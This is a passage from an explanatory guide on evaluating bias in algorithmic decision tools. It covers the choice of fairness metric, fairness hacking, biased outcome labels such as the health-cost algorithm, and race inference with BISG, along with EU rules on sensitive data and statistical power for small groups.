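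In an invented example, a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues. When it predicts that someone will reoffend, it is correct about 75% of the time for both groups. Among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly flags 20 of 34 Greens (59%) and 5 of 62 Blues (8%). Among people who will reoffend, it misses 6 of 66 Greens (9%) and 22 of 38 Blues (58%). Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues.

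Hellman accepts Corbett-Davies and Goel's point that such a difference can arise without a double standard, so she treats it as a warning. In her view, the people responsible should then check the data with extra care and ask whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. For example, a parole board might find that prisoners who were abused as children reoffend more often. Even if that is accurate, counting the abuse against them penalizes them for a wrong that someone else did to them.

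This test will often raise false alarms. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although nothing is wrong. Hellman can reply that people in room A have no history of mistreatment, while for race there are good reasons to suspect both bad data and past injustice. The test can also miss cases that warrant investigation. The hiring tool in the first section has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups, so the ratio is 1 for each, yet group B's impact ratio is only 0.76.

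### Who each mistake hurts

Hellman also distinguishes between what a prediction gives people reason to believe and what they should do about it. She describes a doctor who recommended rabies injections for a baby after a bat got into the house. The doctor thought infection very unlikely, but untreated rabies is fatal. In her view, predictive parity and calibration concern belief, whereas fairness usually concerns action, and the right action depends on the consequences of being wrong.

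A wrong yes and a wrong no usually hurt different people, and one is often much worse than the other. If an evaluation is meant to find unfair harm, the evaluator should choose a metric that compares, across groups, how often the worse mistake happens to the people it could hurt.

When a screening system decides which job applicants get an interview, passing an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour or so of the employer's time, while rejecting a suitable one may deprive that person of a job. That harm is a reason to compare groups by true positive rate, the share of suitable applicants who pass, but employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed. The selection rate is therefore the practical choice, because it needs no such data. An evaluator who chooses it must also argue either that the groups are about equally able to do the job or that any difference in their recorded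 qualifications is itself suspect. An employer with good evidence of a real difference could reasonably dispute the choice.

In pretrial detention, a false positive jails someone who would not have committed a crime, which is a reason to choose the false positive rate as the metric. Because that rate also depends on how risk is distributed within each group, the evaluator should publish the threshold and a calibration test with it, and explain any gap between groups. Forcing the rates to be equal could cause the harm that Corbett-Davies and Goel describe.

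Detention also affects people whom the tool never scores. Hellman discusses a proposal by another law professor, Aziz Huq, to weigh the harms and benefits for Black people as a whole, including those whom detention protects from crime. She replies that a benefit to one person doesn't make up for unfairness to another. If an exam wrongly gives well-prepared men low grades, other men may face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fairer to the men who took it.

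The priorities are reversed when a model examines photographs of skin to decide which patients should see a specialist. A false positive leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry, while a false negative may leave a cancer untreated, so the evaluator should compare false negative rates. In an invented test on 1,000 patients with lighter skin and 1,000 with darker skin, 100 in each group have cancer and the model refers 150 from each. The selection rates are equal, but if the model refers 95 of the lighter-skinned patients with cancer and only 80 of the darker-skinned ones, it misses five cancers in the first group and 20 in the second. Unlike the employer, the hospital can find the missed cases by following up the patients it did not refer, though this may take years.

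Even a well-chosen metric measures harm only indirectly. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) argues that meeting a fairness metric does not always equalise the benefits and burdens that led people to adopt it. In pretrial detention, for example, judges could hold one group for days and another for months even if both groups have the same false positive rate. The paper also warns that optimising for a metric can have side effects. The hospital could equalise its false negative rates without helping anyone, by missing 20 cancers among lighter-skinned patients too.

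### One dataset, several verdicts

An earlier study from Eticas, the company behind the Barcelona audit, shows how much depends on the choice of metric. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) trained simple models to predict high earners in the Adult Income data, then judged the same predictions by the criteria used in demonstrations of two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas. Here, selection means a prediction of high income, and each ratio divides the figure for women by the figure for men, or the figure for non-white people by the figure for white people.

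| Toolkit and measure | Women and men | Non-white and white people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360: gap in selection rates | 15.8 points: bias | 7.2 points: no bias |
| AI Fairness 360: ratio of selection rates | 0.35: bias | 0.64: bias |
| AI Fairness 360: gap in true positive rates | 5.2 points: no bias | 1.2 points: no bias |
| Aequitas: ratio of false positive rates | 0.33: fail | 0.70: fail |
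| Aequitas: ratio of false negative rates | 1.12: pass | 1.03: pass |

An evaluator could use three of these rows to report that the model has no racial bias, or the other two to report that it does. The first two rows use the same two rates. The published results imply that the model predicted a high income for about 20% of white people and 13% of non-white people. The model passes if the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other, but fails if the evaluator divides them.

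Potential harm cannot determine the choice of metric here, because the predictions are not used to make any decision. If a bank offered credit cards to everyone with a predicted high income, a false positive would benefit the person, and women would get that benefit a third as often as men. If a charity refused help to the same people, false positives would cause harm, mainly to men. Aequitas's guidance makes a similar distinction, recommending equal false positive rates when the decision is a punishment.

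Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude instead that all these metrics are inadequate because none of them tests the data itself. In the original records, the share of high earners is 19 percentage points higher among men than among women, a wider gap than in the model's predictions. They also found that white people and men were overrepresented in the data relative to the US population. However, they compared 1994 records with the 2020 census, so part of the difference by race may reflect population changes since 1994. Their checks can reveal problems that a metric misses, but an evaluator who runs them still has to decide which gap in the decisions matters.

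### Choosing after seeing the results

Because many metrics are defensible, a tester can look at the results first and then find a reason to prefer the favorable ones. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result appears statistically significant. A tester might calculate many metrics and publish only those the system passes, or add and remove protected attributes until the disparity disappears.

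*Fairness Hacking* calls Northpointe's defence of COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking. That accusation is hard to prove, because predictive parity is a respectable criterion and Northpointe may sincerely have thought it the right one. But when a company first explains its choice of metric after critics have published bad results on another, outsiders can't tell whether it believed the metric was right or chose it because the results looked better.

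The tester can also vary the data and the details of the test. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) obtained widely different values of a fairness metric for the same model by changing only how they evaluated it. Changes such as leaving out some people, merging small groups or moving the threshold can each look reasonable on their own.

A developer can also hack the choice of model, which *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking. Many models may be about equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups, and a developer who searches through them for the fairest may pick one that only looks fair by chance on the data used. Suppose a vendor trains 20 models that would all pass 50% of group A and 38% of group B in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.76. The vendor tests each on a different sample of 200 applicants from each group. By chance, about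 a third of the models will score 0.80 or more, and the best will typically score about 0.94. The vendor could sell that model and advertise its score, but its ratio among future applicants would still be about 0.76. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) raises the related concern that a duty to report fairness gains on training data could encourage manipulation.

This kind of hacking doesn't require dishonesty. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may believe that each adjustment improved it. Testing the final version once, on data that wasn't used to choose it, guards against a model that passed by luck. New data won't stop a tester from choosing a convenient metric, so the tester also has to write down the metric and the reason for it before seeing any results.

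The reason for choosing a metric matters as much as the metric, because it gives critics something to dispute. For the warehouse tool, an employer might write: "We will compare selection rates, because applicants stand to lose an interview and we cannot learn how those we reject would have performed. We assume that male and female applicants are about equally able to do the work. We will use every application we receive from July to December, and also publish the share of the men and the share of the women we hire who complete probation." A critic could challenge the assumption about ability or argue that six months is too short, but the employer couldn't switch to another metric in January without anyone noticing.

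A company could still run the test privately, choose a metric it passes and backdate the reason. This is much harder if the test uses applications that have not yet arrived or if the plan is lodged with an outside body. The tester can still examine other metrics, provided that the record labels them as later additions. If several choices seem equally defensible, the tester can run every reasonable combination and publish the full range of results, a method called multiverse analysis. Passing under nearly all combinations is much stronger evidence than passing only under the one the vendor reported.

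## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

After choosing a metric, an evaluator still has to decide what counts as a correct decision. True positive rates, false positive rates, predictive values and calibration compare a system's output with a recorded outcome, such as an arrest, a medical bill or a supervisor's rating. If the record is wrong more often for one group than for another, an evaluator can do every calculation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

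### What the record stands for

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the social sciences' distinction between a construct and its operationalization. A construct is something people want to know but can't observe directly, such as a patient's need for care. Its operationalization is what they measure instead, such as spending on that patient. The makers of COMPAS wanted to predict reoffending, which they defined as a new arrest within two years. But arrest records include wrongful arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest.

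Errors in recorded data distort a comparison when they differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Anyone who compared the sexes using those profiles would overestimate the difference in height.

Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and it can be checked in several ways. Many US school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, which suggests that the measure is unstable. Another teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents, so the measure also seems to disagree with other evidence of teaching quality.

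### Spending in place of medical need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Many use commercial software to choose the patients by predicting who will need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and target, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

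The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

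The bias arose because the developer had trained the software to predict total medical costs, and the hospital treated the result as a prediction of need. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients received less care because of poverty, distrust and the way doctors treat them. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient the same score as a healthier white patient.

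The software was close to calibrated for cost, the outcome it predicted, so an evaluator who compared the scores with costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. These shares imply that the software selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients, an impact ratio of 0.63 for white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, the software would have appeared to favour Black patients, but they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

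To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated selecting patients without it. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe this rise as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no software could know in advance. When Obermeyer and colleagues did train new models on different targets, the effect was smaller, though still large:

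| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain.

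The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758.

### How biased labels make a biased tool look equal

The hiring tool in the first section passed 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. Suppose those labels came from recruiters who read all 2,000 applications and wrongly marked 200 qualified members of group B as unqualified. If the tool treats those 200 like everyone else marked unqualified, it passes 40 of them.

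| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 | 280 of 500 |
| Unqualified, passed | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 | 100 of 500 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The tool has equal error rates when measured against the recruiters' labels, but it actually rejects 44% of the qualified people in group B and 20% of those in group A. The impact ratio of 0.76 would still have been a warning, but the employer could have explained it away by noting that the recruiters had labeled only 30% of group B as qualified.

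### Resampled hiring data

In *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), Sariola, Button and colleagues looked for the same effect in real employers' decisions. They used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés, comparable except for the applicant's age, to 13,371 US job openings. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

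Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a company might when automating its hiring. They also tried the common remedy of deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model selected the top 16% of applicants. The main measure was the gap in false positive rates, meaning how much more often the model selected younger applicants than older ones among those who should not have had a callback.

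Without the remedy, one type of model, a random forest, favoured younger applicants by 3.8 percentage points. With it, the model appeared to favour older applicants by 3.1 points, but that test still treated employers' biased callbacks as correct.

Because the résumés were comparable by design, employers who ignored age should have called back both groups at the same rate. Sariola and colleagues therefore changed labels in the test data, removing callbacks from younger applicants and giving them to older ones until the rates matched. Measured against these repaired labels, the same resampled model favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. The gap was 9.5 points for a neural network, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%. Repairing the random forest's training labels as well reduced its gap to 1.7 points.

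In ordinary hiring data, age may also be linked to skills. To imitate this, the researchers selected a sample in which 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants spoke Spanish, a skill employers valued. The resampled neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the recorded callbacks, but favoured younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

The experiment gives good evidence that the original labels were biased, but the size of the remaining gap is less certain. An algorithm chose which labels to change, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that it may introduce biases of its own. The procedure, as published, gives callbacks to the older applicants whose chances seemed least affected by their age. This contradicts the paper's explanation and may be a misprint.

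The models also predicted callbacks poorly. Given a random applicant who got a callback and a random one who didn't, they ranked the first higher only 58% or 59% of the time. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a tool can look neutral because it performs its task poorly, so a more capable model might have shown larger gaps.

### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

Employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. Similarly, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, a bank does not observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

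If a tool decides which applicants to accept, outcomes are recorded only for those it accepts. Among them, the true positive rate is 100% for every group, no matter how many good applicants the tool rejects.

Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 540 of those approved in each group repay. The selection rates and predictive values are equal. But if 100 of the rejected applicants in group A and 300 in group B would also have repaid, the bank approved 84% of the applicants in group A who would repay and only 64% of those in group B. The bank's records show only that each figure lies between 57% and 100%.

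*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) suggests predicting the missing outcomes with another model. The predictions are sound only if rejected people resemble accepted people with the same recorded details. They could fail if loan officers rejected people for reasons they did not record.

Differences between decision-makers can also help estimate outcomes that were never observed. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) studies bail in New York City, where some judges release more defendants than others. To calculate a false positive rate, the researchers need to know how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if judges had released everyone. The outcomes of defendants whom only lenient judges release provide some of this information, if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

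A bank can get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. It would lose some money but learn how these applicants repay. Courts can't easily run the same experiment with defendants they consider dangerous.

### What an evaluator can do

The health-care study shows the value of a second outcome measure, because comparing the scores with blood tests exposed the problem with using costs as the prediction target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A yes-or-no answer might not have exposed the problem, because using costs was standard across the industry. Even illness counts may miss some need, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

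The second measure must not share the first one's flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of another tool that also predicts arrests, which would give false reassurance about both.

An evaluator can also have experts relabel a sample without seeing the original label or the person's group. In the invented hiring example, 100 randomly chosen group B members labeled "unqualified" would include about 29 qualified people. The experts might share the recruiters' prejudices, so the evaluator should have them work independently and should report how often the experts disagree.

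Software can look for suspect labels with less effort by flagging cases where a model's prediction differs from the label. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on labels that mark out regions of images. The method worked for moderate errors but became less sensitive when the model had learned the errors. A flag is therefore a reason to check the label by hand, but the absence of flags does not prove that the labels are sound.

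If no better labels are available, an evaluator can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong the existing ones would have to be to change the conclusion. In the hiring example, suppose recruiters had wrongly rejected 28 qualified people in group B instead of 200. Those 28 are only 4% of the 700 labelled unqualified, but they would be enough to create a five-point gap in true positive rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of analysis for tools that use arrests to stand in for offences. On two criminal justice datasets, they found that even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on a conclusion.

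### Can a fair test certify a bad objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit often begins after an institution has decided what its system should do. A welfare agency could use a model that detects overpayments equally well in every group to enforce a policy that is too harsh on all of them. They warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes a compliance test and is then presented to the public with an auditor's authority. They want audits to establish who chose the objective, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and how people can contest a decision.

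The health-care case, their main example, supports only part of this objection. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bad target by comparing groups at the same score, an ordinary method of bias evaluation. They succeeded because they tested the software against the programme's purpose, which was to help patients with complex needs, as well as against the costs it predicted.

The comparison could not establish whether extra care should go to the sickest patients. Health systems assume that these patients will benefit most from it. If some healthier patients would benefit more, a tool that measured sickness perfectly in both groups could still send nurses to the wrong people.

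An evaluator can record who chose the objective and why the outcome represents it, and can limit the conclusion to what that outcome measures. For example, an evaluator could accurately have said that the software predicts spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but not that it selects patients fairly. Statistical skill does not give an auditor the authority to decide whether a welfare or detention policy is just. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose including such questions in existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, and giving the people affected a say before launch.

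Kusner and Loftus argue in a 2020 article, reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that sometimes the right decision is not to use an algorithm. They see a warning sign when a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the data. An evaluator would then struggle to find a second outcome measure free of the same bias.

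## Missing group data, small groups and chance

After choosing a metric and checking the recorded outcome, an evaluator has to sort people into groups. Often nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. Even with complete records, a group may be so small that chance could explain the result.

### Asking people

Asking people is the simplest way to learn their race or whether they have a disability, but evaluators can't always ask. US companies that issue credit cards and car loans must show that they don't discriminate by race. But Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) that these companies aren't allowed to ask applicants about race, except in a voluntary question used only to check compliance. Health plans can ask new members about race and ethnicity but cannot get the same information about existing members.

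Where asking is allowed, many people don't answer, as in the pymetrics study. The timing of the question can also distort the result. Suppose the employer in the first section surveys applicants after telling them the result, and 80% of those who passed reply but only 40% of those who were rejected. In group A, 400 people who passed and 200 who were rejected reply, so the selection rate appears to be 67%. In group B, the numbers are 304 and 248, which gives 55%. The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.83, enough to meet the four-fifths rule, even though people with the same result were equally likely to reply in both groups. The employer can avoid this by asking on the application form and hiding the answers from whoever makes the decision.

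### Inferring race from names and addresses

If evaluators can't ask, they can estimate. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census figures to estimate a person's race from their surname and home address. For each race, the evaluator multiplies two numbers: the share of people with that surname who belong to the race, and the share of the race's whole population that lives in that neighbourhood. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives a probability:

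P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / sum of the same product over all races

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 of the country's white people and 5 in every 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 2.0/2.6, or 77%, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

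The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race. If Black people with this surname are less likely than other Black people to live in this neighbourhood, 77% is too high.

Evaluators usually turn the probabilities into labels. They assign a person to a group if the probability that the person belongs to it is above a threshold, such as 80%, and drop anyone who doesn't reach the threshold for any group. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. Other researchers then found that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities, and Chen and colleagues investigated why.

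In one invented example, 100 loan applicants live in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. Group A makes up 70 of the rich applicants and 30 of the poor ones, and group B makes up the rest. The bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An evaluator who infers group from address labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B, and so measures approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The labelling errors inflate the gap because they are linked to the outcome. The 30 members of group B mislabelled as A all got loans, and the 30 members of group A mislabelled as B were all turned down.

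Chen and colleagues propose counting each person as a fraction of each group instead of using labels. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. The table compares the two methods under three lending policies. The first two are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third is the second with the groups' approval rates swapped.

| Approval rates in the rich and poor neighbourhoods | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using fractions |
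|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups: 100% and 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group A: 70% and 20%; group B: 80% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Group A: 80% and 30%; group B: 70% and 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Counting fractions gives the right answer when neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval. The method understates the gap if people in group A have a better chance than their neighbours in group B, and overstates it if they have a worse one. The two estimates can both be too high, as in the second row, so the truth doesn't always lie between them.

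Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. The public records omit surnames, so they inferred race from census tract alone and compared the results with the applicants' answers. Giving each applicant a single race label made approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants look lower than they were, which exaggerated the gap with white applicants. This happened because the method tends to identify Black and Hispanic applicants only where their own group predominates, and those applicants were approved less often than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere. Using fractions instead understated the gap.

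Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and the exaggeration grew. Chen and colleagues nonetheless warn against simply choosing a low threshold, which did better on these data only because two errors happened to offset each other.

When group membership is unknown, evaluators can estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group and count the person fractionally toward each. If the estimates use all of an AI model's inputs, this counting introduces no bias, because two people with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race. Evaluators of human loan officers don't have this advantage. The probabilities must still be accurate for the people who apply, and those based on census figures may not be, because the census describes everyone who lives in an area.

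### Combining separate datasets

A bank may know its customers' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, while a census table gives ethnicity by occupation. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) work out what an evaluator can learn about a disparity from two such datasets when no record contains all the variables.

In an invented example, a bank receives applications from 100 manual workers and 100 office workers, and approves the 40 manual workers and 70 office workers who have enough savings. According to the census, group B makes up 50% of manual workers and 20% of office workers, so the evaluator expects 70 applicants from group B and 130 from group A. Neither the bank's data nor the census shows how many applicants in each group had enough savings. All 110 approvals could have gone to group A, or as many as 60 could have gone to group B and the other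 50 to group A, so group B's selection rate divided by group A's could be anywhere from 0 to 2.2.

The evaluator has to add an assumption to get a single figure, for example that savings and ethnicity are unrelated among people with the same occupation. Group B would then receive 20 approvals among manual workers and 14 among office workers, and the ratio would be 0.83. But if group B's manual workers have less savings than other manual workers, perhaps because their parents were poorer, the true ratio is lower.

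Ramineni and colleagues tested both approaches. For each of 25,000 simulated cases, they used a fine grid to calculate all the ratios compatible with the two datasets. The true ratio always fell within the resulting range, but the range was 1.83 wide on average, which is seldom narrow enough to show whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule. The midpoint of the evidence, which is the average of all the possible ratios, was almost unbiased across the cases, but its errors had a standard deviation of 0.41, so it could be far off in any one case. The simulated populations were also random, and a real population may not resemble the average of all possible populations.

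For a model trained on the Adult Income data, every ratio in the range was below 0.8, so an evaluator could still report a disparity between women and men without knowing any individual's sex. Estimates that relied on an added assumption missed the true ratio by 0.05 or 0.16 for that dataset, depending on the assumption, and by 0.001 or less for race in the COMPAS data. The method for finding the range has so far handled only three yes-or-no variables, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

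In a companion paper that shares the main title, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) use similar assumptions to generate synthetic people who have all the attributes, then test a model on them. They report that the fairness results closely matched those from real people. In one of the tests, the variable linking the two datasets was a person's relationship to others in the household, where values such as "husband" and "wife" reveal sex. That made the test easier than the problem facing a bank that can link its data to the census only by occupation.

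### When European law allows sensitive data

Privacy law may restrict an evaluator's collection of real group data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not among them, so a European company can usually test for age bias more easily than for racial bias.

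The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for companies that build high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved that exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that build or use any other AI system or model. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of a service.

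The processing must be "strictly necessary" for finding and correcting bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. Six further conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation protects the data with up-to-date measures such as replacing names with codes.
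- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition makes the methods above legally relevant. If a company could measure a disparity well enough by linking its records to a census table, it might have no right to ask customers about their ethnicity. It would have a good argument for asking if the linked data gave a range from 0 to 2.2.

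Other conditions could make outside checks harder. Article 4a contains no exception for independent auditors, so a company that gives them individual records risks breaking the fourth condition. Once the company deletes the records, nobody can recount them. The company could reduce both problems by publishing or sharing counts of each type of decision for each group, which Zaccour and colleagues found were usually enough for an auditor to reach the right conclusion.

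The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, had objected to an earlier draft. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the wider exception in principle, because undetected bias can harm far more people than the processing does. But the draft required only that the processing be "necessary", and they feared that companies would abuse the exception for systems that posed little risk. They asked lawmakers to restore the strict necessity requirement, limit the exception to sufficiently serious risks and give examples.

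The final text restores strict necessity and includes the permit example. For systems outside the high-risk class, it specifies which kinds of bias count but not how serious the risk has to be, so a company will have to judge that and defend its decision to a regulator. It also states that the exception for these systems creates no duty to test them, which settles an ambiguity the authorities had pointed out. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the European Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on the two laws, which were to cover bias detection.

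### Could the gap be luck?

Suppose the evaluator knows everyone's group, and a tool selects 15 of 30 men and 12 of 30 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 0.8. Selecting three more women would have made the rates equal.

The standard way to check for luck is the two-proportion z-test from the pymetrics study, which measures the gap against the usual effect of chance:

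z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the combined rate, 27 of 60, or 45%. The denominator is 0.128, so z is 0.10/0.128, or 0.78. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the long-run rates were equal, that would happen about 5% of the time, and a gap at least as large as this one would happen about 44% of the time.

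A confidence interval for the impact ratio is more informative. If the tool selected a people from one group and b from the other, the evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the impact ratio, then adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

and converts the two results back into ratios. For 15 and 12 selections, the square root is 0.289, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.41. The tool might select women less than half as often as men in the long run, or about 40% more often.

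These formulas are unreliable when very few people are selected. An evaluator can instead use Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways to distribute the jobs among the applicants. In the EEOC's example, an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women. If the employer had chosen four of the 30 applicants at random, women would have received at most one job about 59% of the time.

The z-test also assumes that the decisions are independent. A face recognition system that confuses one volunteer with a stranger will often do it again, so 100 passes by ten volunteers give much less information than 100 passes by different people. When volunteers pass more than once, the evaluator should count people instead of passes, or use a method that allows for repeated results from the same person.

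Chance matters even when the data cover every applicant from last year. A customer usually wants to know how the tool will treat the next applicants, and last year's are only a sample of the people it could have assessed. Chance is irrelevant to a question about the past, such as how many women got an interview, because the data include everyone the question covers.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

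With 30 men and 30 women, the tool could select 15 men and 8 women, an impact ratio of 0.53, and the difference would still not be statistically significant on the z-test. A vendor who reported that result as proof of equal treatment would be relying on the test's low power in small groups.

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. To find the group size that gives 80% power, an evaluator can use the formula

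n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For long-run rates of 50% and 40%, this is 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 people in each group. The table shows how much weaker the test is with fewer people.

| People in each group | Chance of detecting a gap of 50% to 40% | 95% interval if the measured ratio is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 0.45 to 1.41 |
| 100 | 29% | 0.59 to 1.09 |
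| 200 | 52% | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| 385 | 80% | 0.68 to 0.94 |

Smaller gaps need far larger groups. Detecting 50% against 45% takes about 1,560 people in each, four times as many for half the gap.

HireVue's minimum of 50 people in each group and 400 overall is too low to support much confidence in a measured ratio above 0.8. Suppose the true pass rates are 50% for a group of 350 and 35% for a group of 50, a ratio of 0.70. The measured ratio would still be above 0.8 by chance about a quarter of the time.

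To show that a tool treats two groups about equally, the evaluator starts by assuming that it doesn't. The whole confidence interval for the chosen measure must then lie above a set standard, such as an impact ratio of 0.8. Statisticians call this an equivalence or non-inferiority test. If a tool passes both groups at a true rate of 50%, the evaluator needs about 315 people in each group for an 80% chance of meeting the standard. Small samples make the standard harder to meet, so vendors gain from testing more people. They would gain from testing fewer if they only had to avoid a significant difference.

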